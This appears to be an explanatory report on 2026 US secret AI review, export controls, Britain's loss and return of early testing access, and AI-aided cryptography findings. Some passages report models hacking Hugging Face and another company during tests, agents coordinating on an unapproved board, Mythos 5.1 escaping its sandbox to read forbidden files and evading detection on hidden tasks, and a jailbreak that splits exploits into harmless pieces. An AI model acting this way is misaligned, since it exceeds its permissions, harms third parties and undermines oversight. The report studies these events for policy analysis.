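Ten days after Trump signed, the government separately used export controls to restrict two models. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export control bureau directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the news station KIRO 7. Anthropic suspended public access worldwide within 90 minutes, according to *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The bureau had never before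 used its export powers to control access to an AI model. It first restored Mythos 5 to a limited set of "trusted partners," without publishing their names or how it chose them, then lifted all the controls on June 30.

On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress.

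So officials can't stop a release under the order, but they can use export controls. They can also ask a company to hold back a model, and the company may agree because it has just seen them use export controls on a rival.

### A document that companies had to remember

On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

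The next day the White House briefed a group of companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Industry had already suggested changes to a draft. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version, and that the companies have since been working largely from memory. This is an odd way to run a scheme that depends on companies following it, because engineers preparing for a review have to rely on what colleagues remember of the document.

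People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". "National security risks" could cover more than the hacking ability named in the order, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

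The definition leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. One argument for excluding them is that they have been some months behind the best closed models. However, a test before release is more valuable for an open model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, while the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it after release, as Anthropic did in June. The administration was considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

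Very little is known about the tests. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people familiar with the plans expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The benchmark for hacking is classified, and the agencies had to write it when models were outgrowing established tests, as Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described in July. Once every leading model can solve every task in a test, officials learn that all of them are above the threshold but not which is the most dangerous. AISI had this problem with The Last Ones and built a harder range. The NSA hasn't said whether it has done something similar.

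Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the terms and names of the participants, and the criteria for giving or refusing access, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold. The government soon handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from them except that two senior White House technology officials took part in the discussions.

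The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

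### What the public learns about the findings

In 2024, CAISI's predecessor published its results on two American models, with margins of error and a list of limitations. CAISI has been similarly open about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. It examined a claim that the model's coding ability fell roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI had written itself, so the answers could not have leaked into the training data.

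CAISI could make this useful correction because it needed nobody's permission to test the Chinese model or publish the result. Its recent findings on unreleased American models, such as GPT-5.5, have mostly reached the public through the developers' own system cards, so the public usually sees them only if the developer includes them.

CAISI's independence from the White House has also come into question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. (The report uses a new name for the centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The White House has an interest in the results because it approves releases and has fought publicly with one of the developers. Informal reporting might not change any finding, but without a published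 version nobody could tell whether a finding had become milder by the time it reached the White House.

The NSA publishes even less. One of its results became public in June because Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned it in a hearing. He said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of its classified targets. The Next Web (2026) added that this was not an attack from outside, that nobody claimed the model had compromised a real system, and that the Associated Press account of the exercise relied on one unnamed official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

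This sounds more alarming than anything AISI has published, but it's much harder to draw conclusions from. The remark leaves out how many systems there were, how well they were defended, whether the model began with a login, whether people helped it, and which version of Mythos the NSA was using. The result would be weaker than the one on Zero Energy if the model started inside an unmonitored network with known flaws, and much stronger if it started outside a well-run network.

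### The report of rejected models

VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, December 6, 2026) that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and asked companies to pause some of their work on cryptography.

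This is one outlet's account. VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, did not name the models or give a source for the rejections. Constantin (2026) repeated the story in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* and noted that her publication had not verified it.

It isn't clear what "rejected" means, since the order gives officials no power to reject anything. A company may have shelved a model after the NSA found something in it, or officials may have refused to let certain customers have it early. Some of the cases may already be public. "Pulled back" fairly describes what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and GPT-5.6 might count too. The report would reveal a much stricter review than the one already known only if it also refers to models the public has never heard of.

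The NSA replied two days later that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". According to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, the agency described its work with the companies as a collaboration against foreign spies seeking their models, research and staff. The quoted statement neither confirms nor refutes VandeHei's claim about the rejections, because it doesn't mention rejected models. An agency could delay one release by two weeks and still reasonably believe that it wasn't slowing the technology down.

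### The dispute over secrecy

The Daily Signal reported two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the framework is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, since publishing it would show foreign hackers what the NSA finds difficult, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The White House has in effect conceded this by saying that the framework is unclassified. That the framework is still changing is an even weaker defence, because a government can date a document and publish a new one when the rules change.

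Some critics think the secrecy helps big companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that the White House mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review, because they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. A developer that knows the rules can also prepare for the review while still training a model, whereas a newcomer that doesn't might lose weeks.

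Few companies can train a state-of-the-art closed model, though, and most of them were probably at the briefing. The bigger advantage may go to the trusted partners. A security company that gets a model a month before its competitors can find flaws in its customers' software first, and its competitors may not know why they are losing business. Protect Democracy adds that independent software developers seem to have no way to become partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to its own party's national committee but not to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out because the list of partners is secret.

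The legal objection comes from the left and the right. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order claimed to set up voluntary testing but had created an involuntary licensing system. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor much the same about the framework.

The administration can argue that companies have agreed to the review and that the order expressly disclaims licensing. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing models with American officials in 2024, long before anyone used export controls on them, and they get expert testing in return. But it is hard to know how freely a company consents after June 12. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the government could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute and that courts would quickly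 stop it if it tried. That may be right about an open attempt, but courts can act only if someone sues, and a developer may well prefer a two-week delay to a legal fight with a government that is also a customer.

Some critics accept a role for the government. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving the government clear authority to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A company could then challenge the evidence against its model, which it can't easily do when the restriction is a request.

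Supporters of a light touch also point to how fast AI is changing. One defender of the administration's approach told Cybersecurity Dive that it did not want bureaucrats to define a field when even the smartest people don't know where it is going. This is a reason to have few rules and change them often, but not a reason to stop companies from keeping a copy of them.

A less sinister explanation is that the government had not yet worked out very much. A columnist at Semafor thought the secrecy did not inspire confidence, but that "there isn't a ball to hide yet", and compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, had complained in June that the government had set up an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" without hiring the experts it needed, PYMNTS reported. The loose definition of a covered model fits this explanation, but VandeHei's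 account of a thorough NSA review does not, though the agency could have become much more thorough between June and December.

### Whether a secret assessment can be a better one

Keeping findings private can improve access, because a company will probably show more to an office that won't publish what it sees. The NSA can also try a model on classified networks and compare the model with what the agency knows about real foreign hackers, which no private tester can do. The NSA may know better than anyone what a model can do to a computer network. When a model does break into a network, the result needs relatively little outside checking.

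Reassuring results need much more checking, and publication has helped with that. Anthropic and AISI both published rates of misbehaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the rates were very different. An official who had seen only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it. The executive order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some outsiders may see the NSA's figures. But a developer whose model has just passed has little reason to look for mistakes in the assessment.

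An agency that wants to use a model also has an interest in its release, or in keeping it from others. That is a reason to have someone else check the agency's tests, even if its testers are honest. A White House office that wants a say in releases is not well placed to do this.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how little outsiders can infer from a decision alone. The public lost access to the model on June 12, and the government lifted its controls 18 days later. When the model returned, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to measure how much harm a jailbreak can do, which suggests that jailbreaks were part of the dispute. But outsiders can't tell whether officials had found a serious weakness that Anthropic then fixed, or had overreacted and needed 18 days to realise it, because the public would have seen the same events either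 way.

The government could let outsiders judge its work without revealing its test questions. For each model, it could publish which version it had access to and for how many days, which safeguards were switched off, how many runs it did, and whether it retested the final version. It could also record before a release what it expects the model to be able to do, and publish that prediction a year later so that people could compare it with what users and attackers had done. Members of the congressional intelligence committees could check the classified part. Warner's remark shows that they already hear about some results, but a senator who gets a one-line summary from the agency's director cannot assess the test.

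Another government could also test the same model independently, and large differences between the results would show that at least one team had missed something. The White House made this harder in September by asking developers to withhold new models from Britain.

Accidents can also show what the tests miss, but only if people hear about them. Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. OpenAI still published a 37-page technical report after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis. The two nonprofits studied about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*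 (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August Meta became the third big developer to disclose that one of its models had hacked another company during safety testing.

These disclosures were useful because other developers could check their own test environments for the same faults. Protect Democracy points out that neither those developers nor independent evaluators can find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of escape.

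## Britain loses and regains early access, June to October 2026

In 2026 American officials also gained influence over what British testers could see. AISI arranged early access with the developers, and the US government had no formal role. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Both companies had reason to take the request seriously, because in June they had seen how quickly the US government could take a model off the market.

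### The June restrictions

At the beginning of June, foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models was growing. The company was extending Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*. On June 9 it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the preceding weeks, AISI, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

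The export directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Read literally, it also applied to AISI's British testers. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and suggests that developers may now need to check their users' nationality.

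Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the safeguards. The letter contained no details. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

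This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have known of something worse. But if Anthropic described the method correctly, officials saw danger in something that soon became an ordinary feature. By September, Anthropic was letting every user of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code.

AISI's clean result and the American finding can both be right, since testers who find no universal jailbreak can easily miss a narrow one. Britain had helped test the model for weeks but apparently had no part in the decision to withdraw it.

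The government eased the limits in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Security leaders had meanwhile complained that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*), but the first step helped only American defenders.

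By July, British access looked normal again. Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5 mainly to American organisations, but AISI had it in time for the test that went wrong that month. The blogger onyxdigital reports in *It was in the system card* that AISI also received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic included AISI's hacking results in that model's system card.

### Anthropic leaves AISI out

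On September 1 Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). All of those partners were American. About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. Kelly noted that it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and similar American organisations had received the model.

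In public, the British government played this down. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to eWeek, and neither side announced an end to the relationship. The mood in private was evidently worse. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

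Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left out AISI in particular. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad. eWeek pointed out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also limited that model to American organisations.

The difference is probably that the White House had already asked Anthropic to wait. The July attack may also have made the company more cautious about outside testing. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the attack and tightened its containment and monitoring. Both explanations could be true, since a company that already had doubts about sending out its strongest hacking model would readily agree to a delay.

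The exclusion probably prevented fewer of the most dangerous hacking tests than it seems, because AISI had paused those tests itself and resumed most of them only around the start of October. But if it had not been excluded, it could have tested the safeguards in September, or run simulations without internet access like those it ran on GPT-6 Astra.

### The White House request

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

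A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said that the request applied to these developers "because they're American companies" and that the US had followed the same policy with every new frontier model.

American officials have a reasonable case for getting access first. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government networks, they will want to repair them before anyone else has the model, and each additional holder is another place it could leak from. The versions most useful to AISI, which have their safeguards switched off, are also the most dangerous if they leak. However, in June the US government had approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, and adding one allied laboratory to that list can't have increased the risk much.

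The argument is even weaker for models already on sale. On September 22, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By the time the story appeared, anyone with an account could try to use those models against an American network. Withholding them from AISI could protect only the unreleased safeguards or the versions without safeguards.

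The official's description of the policy is also hard to reconcile with the summer's events. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release in June, had access to an early version of Opus 5 in July, and tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have finished with each of these models first, in which case the policy already existed and had only become stricter.

Even a short wait can use up all the time available for testing before a release. METR received its first snapshot of GPT-5 four weeks before the release. If American agencies had taken the first three weeks of a similar period, AISI would have had one week. The executive order allows the government up to 30 days, so an American review could take the whole period unless the developer postponed the launch to give Britain time to test.

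Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. His response was restrained, as was the Cabinet Office's. AISI needed both the companies and the White House to cooperate to get its access back, so a public quarrel would have been risky.

### What AISI could still learn

AISI could test the previous model and assume that the new one was similar. This table shows how well that would have worked for Mythos 5.1. The first two rows come from Anthropic's system card, and the third comes from the simulations AISI published in October.

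| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Trials that found a flaw in open-source software | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Simulations in which the model tried to attack an uninvolved person | 60% | 0.3% |

Officials could have judged the hacking ability of Mythos 5.1 well from its predecessor, Mythos 5, but not its behaviour. They would have expected Mythos 5.1 to attack bystanders about 200 times as often as it did in AISI's simulations. That error would have made them too careful, but if the models had come in the reverse order, they would have underestimated the danger.

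A model's abilities can also jump from one release to the next. Before the spring of 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and later about every 4.7 months. On those trends, a model released 12 weeks after its predecessor would handle tasks roughly 27% to 50% longer. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above both trend lines, according to The Decoder. Officials who tested only an older model and allowed for progress at either rate would have badly underestimated them.

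AISI could also test the new model on the day of its release, like any customer. Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the public product had all the capabilities AISI wanted to measure, but its safeguards made them hard to reach. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs against known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on similar work and didn't get a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got one by breaking the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model do the critical parts.

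The two sets of tasks were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that AISI would have seen little of the model's hacking ability through a public account. The public version was much better suited to testing safeguards, because its safeguards were the ones in public use. AISI would probably still have wanted special terms. A company may close an account that keeps trying to break the rules, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which is awkward for a government whose test questions may be secret.

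AISI eventually got more access than an ordinary customer. By October 23, when it published its investigation of the July attack, it had run 300 simulations each with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and could read the models' full reasoning. It therefore got Mythos 5.1 within about seven weeks of the model's release. But it had missed the weeks before the release, when its findings could have changed the safeguards in place at launch.

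How much the delay matters depends on what officials want from a test. A ministry that wants to know how fast models' hacking ability is growing can manage with results that arrive a month late. Those results would still give early warning about models with downloadable weights, because AISI found in 2026 that these were about four to seven months behind the best closed models. A month's delay may be far too long if officials want to find a hole in the safeguards before criminals do.

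Anthropic's detailed system card was available immediately. It noted for each test whether Anthropic had used the protected or the less protected version. It also reported that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It considered Mythos 5.1 among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

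AISI could have used all this information to decide what to test first. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and AISI's simulations later produced a very different estimate from Anthropic's of how often Mythos 5.1 misbehaved.

Finally, AISI could ask CAISI, its American counterpart, for help. Their partnership, signed in April 2024, covers joint testing and sharing access to models. They were still working together in July 2026, when AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI could have told AISI what it found in Mythos 5.1 without giving it the model, though CAISI is part of the same government that had told the companies to wait. There is no public sign that CAISI shared its findings, but such an exchange might well stay secret.

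### The reversal

On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access without repercussions from Washington. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters interpreted the change as part of a softer line on international safety work. On October 9 the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

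The *Telegraph*'s report came 17 days after Politico's and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. The 40-day figure is the better measure of how long AISI went without dependable early access to Anthropic's models.

The reversal allows companies to share models but doesn't require them to, and there is little public evidence of what they have shared since. As of November 17, AISI's list of publications included no test of an unreleased American model after the reversal. On December 1, AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already public. OpenAI must have cooperated, because AISI had a version without the usual cyber safeguards, but AISI may not have had the model before release.

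There is even less evidence for Anthropic. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the November model as available to vetted organisations and no longer mentions a restriction to American ones. It names no government tester, though one would not expect a product page to do so. The most recent clear case of British pre-release testing is therefore GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before the reversal. AISI may have tested other models, since its results often appear weeks later or only in a developer's system card.

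### Canada, Japan, Australia and other allies

The press reports about the September request concerned only Britain, probably because no other ally regularly received American models before release. Canada, Japan and Australia all have institutes or partnerships for this kind of work, but there is no clear public evidence that any of them has early access comparable to AISI's.

Some other governments may learn about new models through Britain. AISI announced a partnership with Canada's institute in 2024. In May 2026 it agreed to collaborate with Australia's institute on evaluation methods and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing AI risks. AISI's summary of its American agreement mentions sharing access to models, while its summary of the Australian one mentions only methods and findings. If AISI can't test a model,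 its partners may not get British findings on it either. Japan has an institute modelled on Britain's, but even less is known about what it receives.

Companies and agencies in allied countries can sometimes use a restricted model even if their government has no special right to test it. The expansion of Mythos Preview in early June gave them this kind of access. With Mythos 5.1, allies again had to wait while American organisations got access first. The technology site tbreak told readers in the United Arab Emirates that they could buy Fable 5.1 on its first day but would have to wait for Anthropic and the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1. Officials in Canberra or Tokyo were in much the same position, unless they had private arrangements.

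### Access that two others can withdraw

AISI needs a developer that is willing to share and an American government that doesn't object. Developers usually have a reason to share, because AISI finds weaknesses in their safeguards. But if the US government objects, Britain has little to offer in return. The US government buys these companies' products, can restrict their exports, and may also have a say in who their customers are. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for their lists of early partners, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary. A company that ignored a US government request so that it could keep its promises to a foreign laboratory would be taking a serious commercial risk.

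Companies don't necessarily like this arrangement. When the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release in June, Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI still complied, and it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models.

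An informal request is also harder to oppose than an export order, which has a date and a scope and can be challenged in court. Britain learned its status in September partly from anonymous sources quoted in newspapers, and the public learned about the reversal the same way. AISI can't easily plan a month of testing or decide how many specialists to hire if a phone call between other people can cancel the work.

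Dependence might also lead AISI to soften what it publishes, though there is little sign of this so far. In August it disclosed what Mythos 5 had done, and on September 28, four days after Politico's report, it published a damaging result about GPT-6 Astra. These findings are probably Britain's best argument for access, because American officials also need to know when an American model is prone to attack strangers, and British testing helped them learn this in both cases.

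Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models before selling them there. This would compel an unwilling company, but if the American government forbade a developer to share a model abroad, the developer could obey both governments only by keeping the model off the British market. An agreement between the two governments that guaranteed AISI a set number of days of access would address the problem more directly. It would have to be firmer than the 2024 partnership, which covered shared access to models but did not prevent the request.

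## The cryptography findings: judging a result whose method is withheld

In December 2026 Britain again had to rely on what Washington would share, this time about a mathematical discovery. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to replace some of their encryption faster, because AI companies had reported discoveries that weakened cryptography in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed three days later that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or describe how they had found the flaws.

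### What kind of weakness this is

Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists some of what cryptography protects, from bank logins and private chats to a city's electrical grid. Much of this protection depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely slow to undo. In elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the most common kinds, a computer chooses a secret number k. It then takes a publicly known point on a curve, G, and adds it to itself k times under a special rule for adding points. The result is the public key:

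Q = kG

G and Q are public. Even when k has 78 digits, a laptop can compute Q from k in well under a second. An attacker has to compute k from Q, and on a curve of the usual 256-bit size, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

A mathematical weakness in an algorithm gives an attacker a shortcut. Programmers can't patch it like a bug, because even software that carries out the algorithm perfectly has the weakness, so they have to switch to another algorithm. That is why the companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed".

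How much a shortcut matters depends on how much work it saves. Suppose an attacker has a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. At 2¹²⁸ steps, finding k would take about 11 trillion years. A shortcut that reduced the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would astonish mathematicians, but the attack would still take 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would take two weeks. A discovery can therefore be important but harmless for now. Nobody has published the real figures for these findings or confirmed that they concern elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

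Officials recommend post-quantum cryptography as the remedy. Cryptographers designed it to withstand a future quantum computer, which could quickly reverse the calculations behind elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA, an older system based on multiplying large prime numbers. NIST's main post-quantum standards instead hide a secret in a large set of equations, each with a small random error. Nobody knows a practical way to solve these equations, although school algebra would be enough if the errors were removed. A shortcut for curves or prime numbers gives an attacker no obvious help in solving them, and the companies say that the new standards do not share the weaknesses they found.

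The new standards could still have weaknesses. On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind these standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) describes this work as a theoretical quantum attack. It came out two days before the NSA's warning, and people easily confused the two. The companies say they are unrelated, and Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said they were "not in the same ballpark". Even so, it would be unwise to build the new algorithms in so deeply that nobody can replace them. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* advises organisations to plan for such changes, because cryptography is developing faster than they are used to.

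### From the companies to the public

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the administration since the summer, according to VandeHei. They told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly. But they are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders can't check this or know how long officials waited before warning anyone. Some delay was reasonable, since the agencies had to examine the findings and prepare advice. The warning apparently came sooner than even the companies had expected.

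The American agencies presumably received enough detail to judge the findings, but there is no public evidence that officials themselves ran the models on cryptographic problems. Some of the urgency in their advice predated the discoveries. Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the operators the NSA was addressing already faced a January 1 deadline. The NSA added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so information that must stay secret for 20 years can be at risk from an attack nobody can carry out yet.

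NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published much less. Its one statement, posted late on December 3, contained no algorithms or technical details, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that the people who know more have had to promise secrecy. Academic cryptographers had mostly stayed silent. That left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information.

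The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. At least one private company, the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, also had a briefing. Matthew Prince, who runs it, wrote that the discovery was "a big deal" and that he couldn't give all the details (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). There is no public sign that the United States briefed any government besides Britain's, so officials in most countries probably knew less than Cloudflare did, although other close intelligence partners of the United States may well have heard the same.

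Outsiders tried to work out the undisclosed details from the official wording. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and a larger, 384-bit curve might serve as temporary substitutes. He also inferred that the attack works on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be a significant threat without major progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA had not mentioned any such progress.

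The inference about ordinary computers is fairly convincing, but identifying the algorithms is harder. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods the government had not approved, including some widely used to secure websites, but the agency might have listed those anyway. On December 3, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Valsorda and these experts could both be right, since a curve can be much weaker than people thought and still too strong for anyone to break.

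The warning probably also helped attackers a little. A mathematician who knows that a shortcut exists will look for it with more confidence.

### Checking the discovery without the model

Officials briefed on a model's hacking ability have to take the company's test results largely on trust. With a mathematical discovery, the company can give them the argument, and a competent cryptographer can check it line by line. The cryptographer can do this whether a person or a machine came up with the argument, and even if the company never lets officials use the machine.

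Officials may not need to see the argument to check the result. Suppose the NSA confirmed that a shortcut existed but refused to reveal it. The British could choose a new secret number k, send the Americans only the public key Q, and ask them to find k. If the Americans sent back an answer, the British could use it to calculate kG and compare that with Q in less than a second. Nobody could pass this test by guessing, and a few correct answers would leave no reasonable doubt that the shortcut existed.

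This works only if the attack is fast enough to carry out. If it would take 40,000 years, the British would have to accept a test on a smaller version. On a 100-bit curve the usual method takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, which is feasible, so the Americans could show that theirs takes fewer. But the British would have to assume that the speedup continues at full size, and some shortcuts work only in small or special cases.

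A demonstration also leaves out much of what defenders need to know. Officials who haven't seen why an attack works can't tell whether a longer key would stop it, or which related algorithms have the same flaw. They have to take it partly on trust that the post-quantum standards are safe from it. The NCSC has not disclosed whether it received the full mathematics, a demonstration or only a description.

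### Judging what the models could find next

Even a complete proof reveals little about the model that helped find it. A reader can't tell whether the model succeeded on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth, or how much computing power it used. The companies wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses while testing the models. That could mean that a model worked almost alone or that experts used one as an assistant.

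VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. To check this forecast, officials would need the models themselves, without the safeguards that block such work, and a very large computing budget; they can't check it by rereading the existing proof. They could give the models weakened versions of real algorithms, gradually restore the full strength, and measure how much further the models get with each increase in computing power. Even if the models failed, officials couldn't rule out a future break, because one good idea in thousands of long runs might be enough.

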